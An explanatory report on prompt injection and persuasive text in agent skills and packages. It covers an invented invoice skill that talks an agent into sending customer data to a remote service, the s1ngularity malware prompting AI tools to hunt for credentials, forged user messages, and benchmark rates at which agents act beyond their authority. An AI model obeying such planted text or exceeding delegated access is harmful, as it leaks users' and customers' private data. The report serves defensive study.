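# Persuasion-based attacks on language-model agents: packages that talk an agent into leaking data

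## How text in a package can make an agent leak data

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words. The model reads a request and selects steps, such as opening a file, running a command or sending an email, and the surrounding software carries them out. Agents gain many of their abilities from packages that other people publish, and some of these packages consist mostly of plain-language instructions. An attacker can therefore expose private data without writing malicious code, by publishing a package whose text gives the agent a reason to send the data to an outsider. The agent sends it using access it already has.

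The practice has no settled name. Researchers and companies discuss it under prompt injection, instruction hijacking and the social engineering of agents.

### The agent loop and the context window

Codex, a software agent from OpenAI, is an example of how agents work. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that the agent first assembles a text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the agent performs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message for the user, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

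Bolin uses "context window" to mean the largest number of tokens (small units of text) that a model can handle in one call, and the whole prompt has to fit within that limit. In this report, the term means the text itself. In Codex, the text starts with system text, tool descriptions and standing instructions. It continues with a statement of file and network permissions, the contents of any instruction files, details of the user's machine and then the request. Results of tool calls follow as the work proceeds.

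The opening messages carry roles, which give the model some indication of how much weight each message deserves. The system's role ranks above the developer's, which ranks above the user's. But Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably rank instructions by origin, because everything reaches them as one sequence of tokens. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes the same weakness in current agents, which generally have to combine a developer's trusted instructions with outside data in a single input.

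### Packages, skills, registries and identity files

A package here means anything a third party publishes for installation or loading, such as a code library, a tool description, an instruction file or a skill. A skill is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a short description and a set of instructions. The folder sometimes includes scripts as well. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. A new employee has good reason to follow the employer's guide, but anyone may have written a skill from a public site, so following it can be a security risk.

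Skills enter the context window in stages. When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill. If a request matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md, and it may then open other files or run scripts that the instructions mention. According to the documentation for the open standard, Agent Skills, this staged loading keeps many skills available while using little context. A harmful instruction can therefore stay unread in an installed skill until an ordinary request leads the agent to load it. Anthropic warns that a malicious skill can direct its model, Claude, to exfiltrate data, which means sending it somewhere the data's owner did not approve. The company advises users to read the files of any skill from a less trusted source before using it.

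Most users find skills through a registry, a public site from which they install packages, much as programmers get code libraries from npm and PyPI. ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to its owner's files and messaging accounts. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone with a sufficiently old GitHub account can publish there, and the registry runs automated checks on uploads. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, cite at least 67,453 skills on ClawHub, more than 963,000 on skills.sh and 2.27 million collected SKILL.md files on SkillsMP, though they suspect that the sites count differently.

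Some agents also load an identity file, which describes who the agent is and how it should behave in every session. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md. According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software inserts it into the context window on every turn of a normal session, along with files about the user and past events. Elsewhere, OpenClaw describes SOUL.md as the assistant's high-priority layer for behaviour, tone and goals. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes a rule that private things stay private and advice to ask before acting externally when in doubt. It also invites the agent to revise the file over time and to tell the user about any change. If text from a package were added to such a file, it would remain there after the task ended.

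### The invoice example

In an invented example, a bookkeeper asks an agent to format an invoice for a customer. The agent can read the firm's files and send requests over the internet, because its everyday work requires both. The bookkeeper had already installed an invoice skill from a public registry. Most of the skill's SKILL.md is sensible guidance on layout, numbering and tax lines. But one step, written in the same tone, describes registering with a remote service as part of preparing an invoice, and lists the customer's name, address and amount due among the details to submit.

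| Step | What happens | What permitted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bookkeeper installs the skill | The bookkeeper's own decision |
| 2 | The agent loads the skill's name and description at the start of a session | The normal loading process |
| 3 | The bookkeeper asks for the invoice, and the agent reads the full SKILL.md | The match between the request and the skill's description |
| 4 | The agent opens the customer's record | File access from the bookkeeper, which the invoice really does require |
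| 5 | The agent lays out the invoice | The request itself |
| 6 | The agent submits the customer's details to the remote service | General permission to use the network; nobody approved this recipient |
| 7 | The agent reports that the invoice is ready | The normal end of a turn |

The agent used file and network access that the bookkeeper had granted, so no step broke through a security barrier. But nobody gave permission for this service to receive this customer's details, and the agent's settings had no place to record that decision. A prompt asking the bookkeeper to confirm the submission would have created one, if the bookkeeper read it with some care.

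The submission also isn't plainly abnormal, since some honest invoicing tools pass data to outside services. Zhao and colleagues note that a scanner that treated every script's transfer to an external address as malicious would flag legitimate skills too. Whether the step is harmful depends on who runs the service and what the customer and the firm agreed to, and a reader can't determine either from the skill's text.

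An identity file might or might not help here. If the agent runs on OpenClaw with the standard template, its context window holds both the general privacy rule and the skill's specific registration step, and the outcome depends on how the model reconciles them. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its system prompt as advisory and points users who want hard enforcement to tool policies, approvals and sandboxes.

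### Injection, persuasion and disclosure

Indirect prompt injection, the broadest term for this case, means that an agent reads a third party's text while working and treats it as an instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, when most work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They showed that an attacker could plant instructions in a web page, an email or a code repository and wait for an application to retrieve them. They demonstrated this on Bing's chat service, code-completion engines and synthetic applications. They argued that processing untrusted text comes close to running untrusted code, because the line between data and instructions has blurred. CAISI uses the term agent hijacking for the version that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre,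 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, prefers to view the model as a "confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can steer into misusing its own authority.

Skills fit the concept a little awkwardly, because a skill is useless unless the agent follows its instructions, whereas an agent can summarise a web page without obeying anything on it. Zhao and colleagues place the vulnerability in instruction-following itself, since their model of the attack assumes an agent that faithfully executes whatever skill it receives. In the invoice example, ignoring the skill's text would prevent the leak, but the bookkeeper would also lose the layout and tax guidance.

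Persuasive framing is wording that gives the agent a reason to comply. The reason may be authority, membership of a group, a duty or, as with the invoice, the needs of the task. Some injections give no reason and simply command the agent to disregard earlier instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks have moved away from such commands and increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up about a company restructuring. The email described the recipient's assistant as fully authorised and presented submitting an employee's name and address as a compliance step. In testing, it worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to do deep research on the day's emails.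 That rate applies to one email and one rather open-ended request. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* warns that broad requests make it easier for hidden content to mislead a model.

Framing can also appear outside the instructions themselves. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a catalogue of 19 techniques, lists false claims of official status and manufactured urgency, which can influence how an agent orders its actions. Such text contains little that a filter can catch. OpenAI compares detecting it to detecting a lie, often without the context needed to expose the lie.

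The result is voluntary disclosure, meaning that the agent leaks data through its own permitted actions and the attacker exploits no software flaw. "Voluntary" distinguishes this from theft by a hidden program and is not a claim about free will. An attack can have some of these features without the others. Persuasive text might lead an agent to delete files without disclosing anything, and an agent might disclose data in response to a plain command. The invoice case has all three features.

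### The lethal trifecta

Persuasive text cannot cause a leak unless the agent has something to leak and somewhere to send it. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. The bookkeeper's agent meets all three conditions because it can read the customer's record, has loaded the skill and is connected to the network. Without the record, the agent would have no customer details to submit. If the firm's own staff had written the skill, the attacker would have no text in the context window. Without a network connection, the skill might still distort the agent's work, but the details would stay on the firm's machines.

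Users can easily underestimate their exposure to untrusted content. Because they choose to install a skill, they may feel they can trust it, but installing it gives them no information about its author. Data can also get out in less obvious ways. Willison points out that a tool able to load an image or fetch a web page can send data out in the address it requests. Schneier (2025), in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, discusses a case of this sort in Notion, a workplace application. Hidden text in a PDF led the agent to collect confidential client data, put it in a web address and pass that address to the search tool, so that running the search leaked the data.

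The trifecta identifies agents that an attacker could exploit but does not predict how often an attempt will succeed. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets fail because safety training makes the model refuse. In August 2026 Anthropic published a stronger result from a test it had commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models. The models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, under a setting that vets actions without asking the user about each one. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. He still thinks that removing one of the three conditions is the only reliable protection, and that outward communication is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits outbound requests, though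 injected text can still affect the answers.

### Code, persuasion and mixtures

A malicious package can also steal data without persuading the agent, most simply by running code at installation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill with a fake driver package whose payload runs with the user's full permissions before the user has issued any command. An invoice skill like this could copy the customer file on the day the bookkeeper installed it. The model's judgement would play no part, and the wording of SKILL.md would only help disguise the attack.

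An attack that persuades by text relies on the model to carry it out. In the invoice example, the agent reads the registration step, composes the submission and sends it with its ordinary tools. Without the sentences about registration, the skill would be harmless. Relying on the model also makes the method less certain to work. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated malicious skills for their benchmark, *MalSkillBench*, and kept only those that behaved harmfully when a real coding agent loaded them in an isolated environment. Verification succeeded for 94.5% of the skills that carried malicious code and for 75.8% of those that relied on malicious instructions.

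In a mixture, text leads the agent to code that does the damage. Zhao and colleagues found a presentation-editing skill whose mandatory final step was to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's file to a third party's server. On its own, the instruction looks like routine housekeeping, and the script's upload is alarming only if the file is sensitive. In *From magic to malware* (2026), Jason Meller of the security vendor 1Password describes a cruder mixture. The most downloaded skill on ClawHub at the time presented a supposed core component as a required dependency, and the installation steps led to software that steals passwords and login sessions. Willison's remaining doubt about Claude Code is also about a mixture, in which a package's documentation could name a second, malicious package as a routine step before running tests.

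Sources draw these boundaries differently, which affects comparisons of their counts. Guo and colleagues distinguish code injection, prompt injection and mixed attacks. Their example of prompt injection is a skill that lists a false prerequisite, which makes the agent download and run a program. Under the division above, that skill is a mixed attack because a program does the final harm. Their code injection category also includes scripts that the agent runs later, not only code that runs at installation.

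The following discussion covers attacks that use text alone to persuade an agent to disclose data itself. In practice, some skills mix persuasion with commands, combining an appeal to join a network with instructions that enrol the agent on an outside server. ClawHub's *Security audit* of one such skill records this combination.

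## Why ordinary software packages offer no direct analogue

The usual defences against malicious packages are designed for packages that do harm through code. Code has a fixed meaning, so a program given the same inputs on the same system does broadly the same thing each time. A defender can scan it for known patterns, sign it so that users can detect tampering, and run it in an isolated environment (a sandbox) to see what it does. These checks lose some of their value if the harmful part of a package is a sentence, though the extent of the loss is disputed and several older kinds of attack resemble this one in part.

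### Fixed code and interpreted text

*SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, contrasts the supply chains of conventional programs and agents. The developers of a conventional program declare the libraries it needs and can check them before release. A request for a library such as numpy leads to one specific file, identified by a hash (a short digital fingerprint). An agent picks up many of its dependencies while it works. In the review's example, an agent booking a trip to Berlin reads a blog that mentions a hotel discount, then downloads a code library that the blog recommends. Nobody could have vetted that library in advance, because nobody knew the agent would choose it.

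A skill from a registry doesn't fit this contrast neatly. Its owner can list it, record its hash and read it before any session begins. Signing works as well for a skill as for a code library, since in both cases a signature confirms who published the file and that nobody has altered it, but not that the contents are harmless. However, the owner can't establish in advance what the text will do. A persuasive SKILL.md has no effect until a model reads it, and the effect then depends on the model, the user's request and whatever else is in the context window.

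The success rate of a persuasive attack can vary widely between models. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, developed deceptive emails against an email assistant running on claude-sonnet-4-6, then tried the best ones unchanged on other models. They worked most often on gemini-3-pro, at 92.6%, followed by gpt-5.2 at 89.3% and gpt-5.4 at 63.3%. A sandbox test of a persuasive skill therefore covers only one model and one set of requests, and the owner may later change either.

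A malicious code library usually runs with the user's permissions, just as an agent manipulated by a persuasive package acts with access the user granted. The difference is that the agent's leak can look like its normal work. Monitoring software has good reason to raise an alarm if a text-formatting library suddenly opens a network connection, but an agent that prepares invoices opens customer records and contacts outside services every day.

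In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) partly tested how much old practice carries over by examining all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for flaws left by accident. Only 44.3% of the skills contained executable code, so a code scanner has nothing to examine in the rest. The skills with code had familiar problems. Of those whose dependencies the researchers could resolve, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability, although an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Flaws in the skill authors' own scripts were more serious, and 21 of the 22 reproduced in a sandbox were exploitable from start to finish.

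Other risks had no counterpart in package managers. SKILL.md files contained between 6.6 and 22.8 times as many risky installation commands as the installation scripts. The software around the agent doesn't run those scripts automatically, but the model may issue the commands it finds in SKILL.md. The team also planted instructions in outside content and gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills. The agent executed the planted payload for 48.5% of them, nearly always in its own command shell before the skill started. The payload reached a flaw inside the skill in only 5.0%, so repairing the skills would not have stopped most of these attacks.

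Li and colleagues studied accidental flaws and the execution of code, so their figures don't measure persuasion. The figures do support a narrower claim than "no analogue", namely that established checks still apply to the code in a skill but cover little of how the text affects the agent.

### The confused deputy

The oldest comparison is *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy's 1988 account of an incident at a computer time-sharing company. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write there, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

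Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which one an action relied on. Adding rules about file names didn't help for long. Each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the test for opening a file eventually needed fourteen logical operators. His remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler could write the debugging output only to that file.

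Much of this carries over to agents. In the invoice example, the bookkeeper's permission to use the network was meant for the bookkeeper's purposes, but the agent used it for a purpose that came from the skill. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a similar failure, in which an agent treats permission for one action as covering another that arrives with it. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's message contained an authorised internal task and an unauthorised message to an outsider, with no forged approval or pressure. Without an explicit rule about outside contact, claude-sonnet-4-6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, gpt-5.4 in 34% and gpt-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for gpt-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

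Hardy's compiler differs from a language-model agent in that its flaw could be fixed for good. The compiler made no judgement about the file name, and a change to the permission system could close the hole. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC post behind the phrase "confusable deputy", that language models are inherently confusable, so designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. A capability could still restrict the agent from outside. If the invoice agent could send data only to the customer's own address, the registration step would fail however well it was worded. But somebody has to know the proper recipients beforehand, and a general-purpose assistant is useful partly because its owner doesn't have to list them.

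One formal account of confused deputy attacks is also hard to apply to skills. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) defines what it means for a program to be free of such attacks and relates the definition to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence protected operations. A skill from a stranger is untrusted input, but a user installs it so that it will influence what the agent does.

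### SQL injection

SQL is a language for querying databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and a carelessly written application passes it to the database as part of a command. Prompt injection is similar. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs, one of which contains a request for approval in hidden text. In both cases, text the designer regarded as data ends up directing the system.

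SQL injection has a reliable fix, the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data to the database separately so that the database never executes the data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent because they don't process instructions and data differently. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark passages as data or train a model to give them less weight, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. Schneier and Raghavan, quoted in Willison (2025), add that an attacker can copy any delimiter a designer introduces.

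David C therefore distrusts any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether, as well as lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can endlessly reword a request. He prefers limits outside the model, including a rule that an agent's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, the invoice agent would have only the privileges of an unknown skill author and could not open the customer's record. He notes that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites already depended on SQL, and that better defaults came only after years of breaches. He expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

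Even if language models had an equivalent of the parameterised query, SKILL.md would still count as instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point about an agent's memory and its dealings with third parties, which also provide instructions by design. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. That statement is acceptable as data, but it matters whether it is true, and an agent that ignored all such statements would also ignore genuine approvals. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a wider problem, in which a model can mistake planted data for other parts of its context as well as for instructions.

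### Phishing, README files and telemetry notices

Phishing messages sent to developers resemble persuasive packages more closely than SQL injection does. The attacker writes to someone who has access, makes a request with a plausible reason, and relies on that person to carry it out. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI later extended the comparison to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so it caps the worker's refunds.

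Familiarity with normal requests seems to help agents refuse unauthorized ones, as one would expect with staff. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents limited authority, then sent requests that exceeded it. With no earlier exchanges, the three models carried out 29.9% to 36.2% of these requests. After a run of legitimate requests from the same sender, the rate fell to 7.0% for claude-sonnet-4-6, but only to about 24% for gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.4.

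The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison with scams misleading. It argues that phishing exploits inattention, trust and haste, which employers can train people to resist. Prompt injection exploits a technical defect that the developer has to fix, so the comparison risks shifting responsibility to users. The argument about responsibility is sound, but training doesn't separate the two cases well, since OpenAI trains its browser agent against an automated attacker. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* suggests a more useful difference. A drive-through worker can ask the boss about a strange demand, whereas a model tends to decide for itself. The essay describes current models as far more gullible than people. Thousands of agents may also run on the same model, so wording that works on one has a good chance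 of working on many.

A README, the introductory file that accompanies most code packages, can also persuade people to leak data, for example by asking developers to send their configuration files to a fake support address. But a developer typically reads the file once and then decides what to do. An agent reads SKILL.md at each use and can act on it within seconds, perhaps while the user is doing something else.

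False telemetry notices are a weaker analogue. Telemetry is the usage data that software sends to its maker, and a dishonest notice may describe the theft of private files as routine collection. But the program sends the files whether or not anyone reads or believes the notice. In the invoice skill, however, the sentence describing a routine submission causes the agent to send the data.

### Two attacks that mixed code with prompts

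Attackers have already combined conventional malware with text meant for language models. In the s1ngularity attack of 2025, they published malicious updates to popular npm packages, including nx. *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), by the identity-security vendor Okta, draws on an interview with Paul McCarty, a researcher at another security company who analysed the malware. When a developer installed an update, a script named telemetry.js searched the machine for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q. It prompted any it found to search the file system and list files likely to contain passwords, access tokens or keys. The attack led to the theft of thousands of developer credentials.

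This attack differs from the invoice example in the order of events. The attacker's code was already running on the victim's computer when it started the AI tool, so the prompt arrived where the owner's request would normally appear. Even a model that perfectly separated the user's instructions from third-party data would have had no reason to treat the prompt as data. The agent's role was to find the files, which ordinary code can also do, though less flexibly.

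The attack supports the claim that text has variable effects. McCarty found at least four versions of the prompt in successive updates, with different success rates on Claude and Gemini. Okta interprets the revisions as attempts to get past refusals, find more files and speed up the search. In McCarty's own tests, the tools sometimes ignored their safeguards. Conventional malware developers also fix bugs, but they rarely have to deal with a program that may refuse to run.

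Koi, a security vendor whose scanner flagged the npm package eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, found that its name imitated a popular tool for checking code and that its README was a copy of the real one. Version 1.2.1 also contained a message, which the program never used, assuring any AI system reviewing the code that the package was safe. The package did not need this message to steal data, because an installation script collected the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to an outside address.

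The attacker wanted a favourable verdict from a scanner, and Koi doesn't know whether any scanner gave one. There is independent evidence for the ordinary malware, since a project of the Open Source Security Foundation identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024. Yet nearly two years later npm still offered the package, vulnerability databases listed only the old version, and downloads were approaching 17,000. Malicious code can be detected because its meaning is fixed, but in this case detection didn't lead to removal. Conventional defences can therefore work less well in practice than in principle, which matters when comparing ordinary packages with persuasive skills.

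### Persuasion or confusion

Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security vendor Zenity, thinks that "prompt injection" is too technical a term and that the attacks are "actually just persuasion". He is quoted in The Daily Perspective's *Enterprise AI Agents Remain Dangerously Vulnerable to Simple Text-Based Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated article that relays his remarks to The Register. According to the article, his team presented Cursor, a programming tool, with a treasure hunt for items that matched the format of secret credentials, and the agent collected them. Snyder (2026), in *This Week in AI Security*, also reports that Zenity wants to reframe prompt injection as persuasion. OpenAI similarly defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI.

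The opposing view is that the model fails to tell whose words it is reading, so it isn't really being persuaded. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for this view in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They built probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a passage, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. They trained the probes on identical web text with different role labels, so that only the labels could account for any difference in that activity. They then labelled real user messages as tool output. In all four models tested, the writing style outweighed the label, and the probes still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from the user.

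This confusion predicted whether the agent would leak data. The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a secret file. They placed the same command in 212 different wrappers, some of which falsely said the user was speaking. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the probes scored the command as least like user text, and 70% of the time when they scored it as most like user text.

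In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested whether the quality of the reasons mattered by adding forged passages, written in the style of a model's private reasoning, to harmful requests in a chat. Passages with absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and those with plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. If the models had been weighing the argument, the absurd passages should have succeeded much less often, and removing the style should have made little difference.

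These results show that an attack can succeed without giving a good reason, but they leave open whether good reasons have an effect. The chat experiment used text that imitated the model's own thinking, and the wrappers varied the supposed speaker, not the justification. The registration step in the invoice skill, by contrast, is openly an instruction in a skill, and it works by seeming to belong to the task.

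Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian regard prompt injection as increasingly a problem of judgement, which puts them closer to Bargury, but some of their findings fit the opposing view. Their emails, refined over repeated attempts, made the assistant send an unauthorised message in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common technique was to forge an earlier message from the user, and the assistant mistook the source, treating the forgery as the user's permission. When the researchers limited the attacker to arguments, such as the harm that delay might cause, it rarely succeeded against claude-sonnet-4-6. Its success rate reached 79.0% against gpt-5.2, but some of those emails broke the rules by claiming that the user had agreed.

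Both weaknesses probably exist, in proportions that vary by model. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) measured how vulnerable agents were to social engineering, with and without added prompt injection. Adding injection raised GPT-5.4's vulnerability score from 18.1% to 68.8% and GPT-6's from 16.9% to 42.5%, but lowered Opus 4.6's from 35.0% to 15.6%, apparently because the injected text made that model more cautious. For most models, injection also reduced the money lost, because it cut short the gradual escalation the scam relied on. The study concludes that resistance to social engineering and resistance to injection are separate abilities.

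### What each view predicts about defences

If confusion about the source is the main problem, the best remedy is a model that reliably tracks where text came from. A command in a web page would then carry no authority, however well argued. Ye and colleagues expect training on known attacks to fail against new wording. They also warn that a model that treats every upload as suspect would begin to resist its owner's legitimate requests. They suggest that a mismatch between a passage's label and the role a probe detects might reveal an attack before the model responds. Even perfect source tracking would give limited protection against attacks in skills, because the model would correctly recognise the text as part of a skill the user had installed and would still have to decide whether to follow it.

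If persuasion is the main problem, a model may correctly identify who wrote a passage and comply anyway. Filters that look for the vocabulary of injection should then perform badly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed by one clause, half of them with a false claim of authority. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the filters scored between 0.43 and 0.59. If persuasion is the main problem, better defences would help the model judge requests, for example through clear limits on what the user has delegated and ways to check a claim. Some attacks would always succeed, as some scams succeed against careful people.

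Both views support limits outside the model. According to The Daily Perspective, Bargury recommends that once an agent has read sensitive information, code should prevent it from sending that information outside the organisation. David C gives much the same advice, starting from the premise that models can't separate instructions from data. Zenity, the company most associated with "persuasion", also accepts that premise in its marketing of hard boundaries, so it doesn't treat the two explanations as mutually exclusive. OpenAI has built a check into ChatGPT that detects when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party and either asks the user to confirm the transfer, showing them the information, or blocks it.

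Better judgement alone can't settle every case. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof considers two situations where the agent has exactly the same evidence, but the action is proper in one and harmful in the other. Suppose the invoice skill's remote service is genuine in one situation and belongs to a thief in the other, and the agent can't verify which. It must submit the customer's details with the same probability, *p*, in both. The thief then succeeds with probability *p*, and the genuine registration fails with probability 1 − *p*, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. The proof doesn't establish that such pairs always exist. That depends on what the agent can check. For example, it could distinguish the two situations by verifying the service's identity or asking the bookkeeper.

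## Experiments on which persuasive framings work on agents

The wording of a request affects how often a model complies, and several research teams have tested which appeals work best. Their results differ between models, but requests that look like part of the agent's current task tend to work well. Overt appeals to authority and urgency seem to work less well on recent agents. The studies mostly used chat requests, emails and web pages, so applying their results to skills involves some guesswork.

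### Early work on chatbots

Researchers first applied the psychology of persuasion to jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to produce content it was trained to refuse. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, listed 40 persuasion techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields. They trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each technique, then tried 33,600 rewrites on GPT-3.5, which had refused all 42 original requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority were among the most effective techniques, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of request. Threats were generally weaker. The best technique also depended on the subject, and logical appeals worked better for unauthorised legal advice than for political campaigning, while the reverse was true of appeals to negative emotion.

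The study is best known for a success rate of over 92% on Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt worked, not the chance that a single persuasive message works. For each of 50 requests, the researchers tried all 40 techniques up to ten times and stopped at the first success, so one request could involve up to 400 attempts. In a shorter, three-round comparison, two Claude models complied with none of the requests. They also resisted almost all the other attack methods in that comparison, so they may simply have had stricter safety training, with no special resistance to persuasion.

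Zeng and colleagues suggest that models respond to persuasion because their training text contains a lot of it. They found that GPT-4 complied slightly sooner than GPT-3.5, and suggested that more capable models might be easier to persuade because they understand the appeal better. In later tests on agents, more capable models have mostly been harder to persuade.

Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, used a shorter list, the seven principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified in people. They rewrote 520 harmful requests according to each principle and tried them on six openly available models. Success rates rose from 1–21% for the plain requests to 28–72% for the persuasive ones. But the comparison favours persuasion, because they tried each request once in plain form and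 seven times in persuasive form. The ranking of the principles also varied between models. Scarcity was the most effective on three models, while authority was the most effective on two and the least effective on another.

In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) achieved higher jailbreak rates by giving the attacking model a range of invented personas. But persuasion was one of their 12 tactics, and they did not measure its effect separately.

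These studies have limited relevance to agents. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and asks for openly harmful content that the model has been trained to recognise. An attacker who reaches an agent through a package or web page is a third party, and may ask for something that looks harmless, such as a click or a routine submission.

### The TRAP benchmark

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested Cialdini's principles on agents that use a browser. They gave the agents 18 everyday tasks on copies of six popular sites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. The tasks included finding a deadline in an email and summarising restaurant reviews. They placed the attack text where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a review or the location field of a calendar event. The text urged the agent to click through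 to another site, and a click counted as a successful attack.

The researchers assembled each attack from five components:

- a button or a hyperlink for the agent to click
- one of the seven persuasion principles
- a technique known to manipulate language models, such as forged reasoning steps or a command to ignore earlier instructions
- a location on the page
- optional tailoring, which mentions details of the user's task

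The main benchmark left out tailoring and used one location per site. It combined the 18 tasks with seven principles and five manipulation techniques to make 630 attacks. Across six models, agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). GPT-5 had the lowest rate at 13%, followed by Llama 4 Maverick at 17%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 20%, GPT-OSS-120B at 27%, Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30% and DeepSeek-R1 at 43%. Llama's low rate may partly reflect a lack of ability, since it completed only 22% of the tasks without an attack. All six models date from 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents, and the comparison between principles is more useful.

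Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the 948 successes. Every principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted to the success rates below.

| Principle | Tendency in people | Success rate in TRAP |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | Doing what others do | 32% |
| Commitment and consistency | Keeping to earlier choices | 31% |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | 25% |
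| Scarcity | Valuing what is limited or about to run out | 24% |
| Authority | Deferring to people in charge | 24% |
| Liking | Agreeing with people one likes | 21% |
| Unity | Siding with one's own group | 18% |

The gap between the top two principles and unity is probably too large to be chance, but the principles themselves may not be the cause. Each appeared in only five templates, and the wording differed in other ways. The social proof text said that others had finished the task by taking the same step, so it also told the agent how to finish. The consistency text said that the reader had always clicked there before. An agent starting a new task has no earlier choice to feel bound by, as a person might, so the text works by supplying a false history. It resembles the forged user messages that worked best for Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian.

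Unity is the principle closest to the appeals to identity in some packages. It ranked last here, but that is only weak evidence that such appeals fail, because a sentence on a web page carries far less authority with an agent than the agent's own identity file.

TRAP also had no control condition with plain wording. Every attack combined a persuasion principle with a manipulation technique, so the results can't show whether persuasion worked better than a bare request to click. Success rates varied about as much across manipulation techniques as across persuasion principles. Attacks ending in an odd string of characters succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 15% for attacks with a command to ignore earlier instructions. The low rate for such commands is consistent with OpenAI's report that real attackers have moved away from them.

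Whether an attack used a button or a hyperlink mattered more than any persuasion principle. In a paired test with 35 attacks on the same email task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked buttons 46% of the time and hyperlinks 6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked buttons 66% of the time and hyperlinks 9% of the time.

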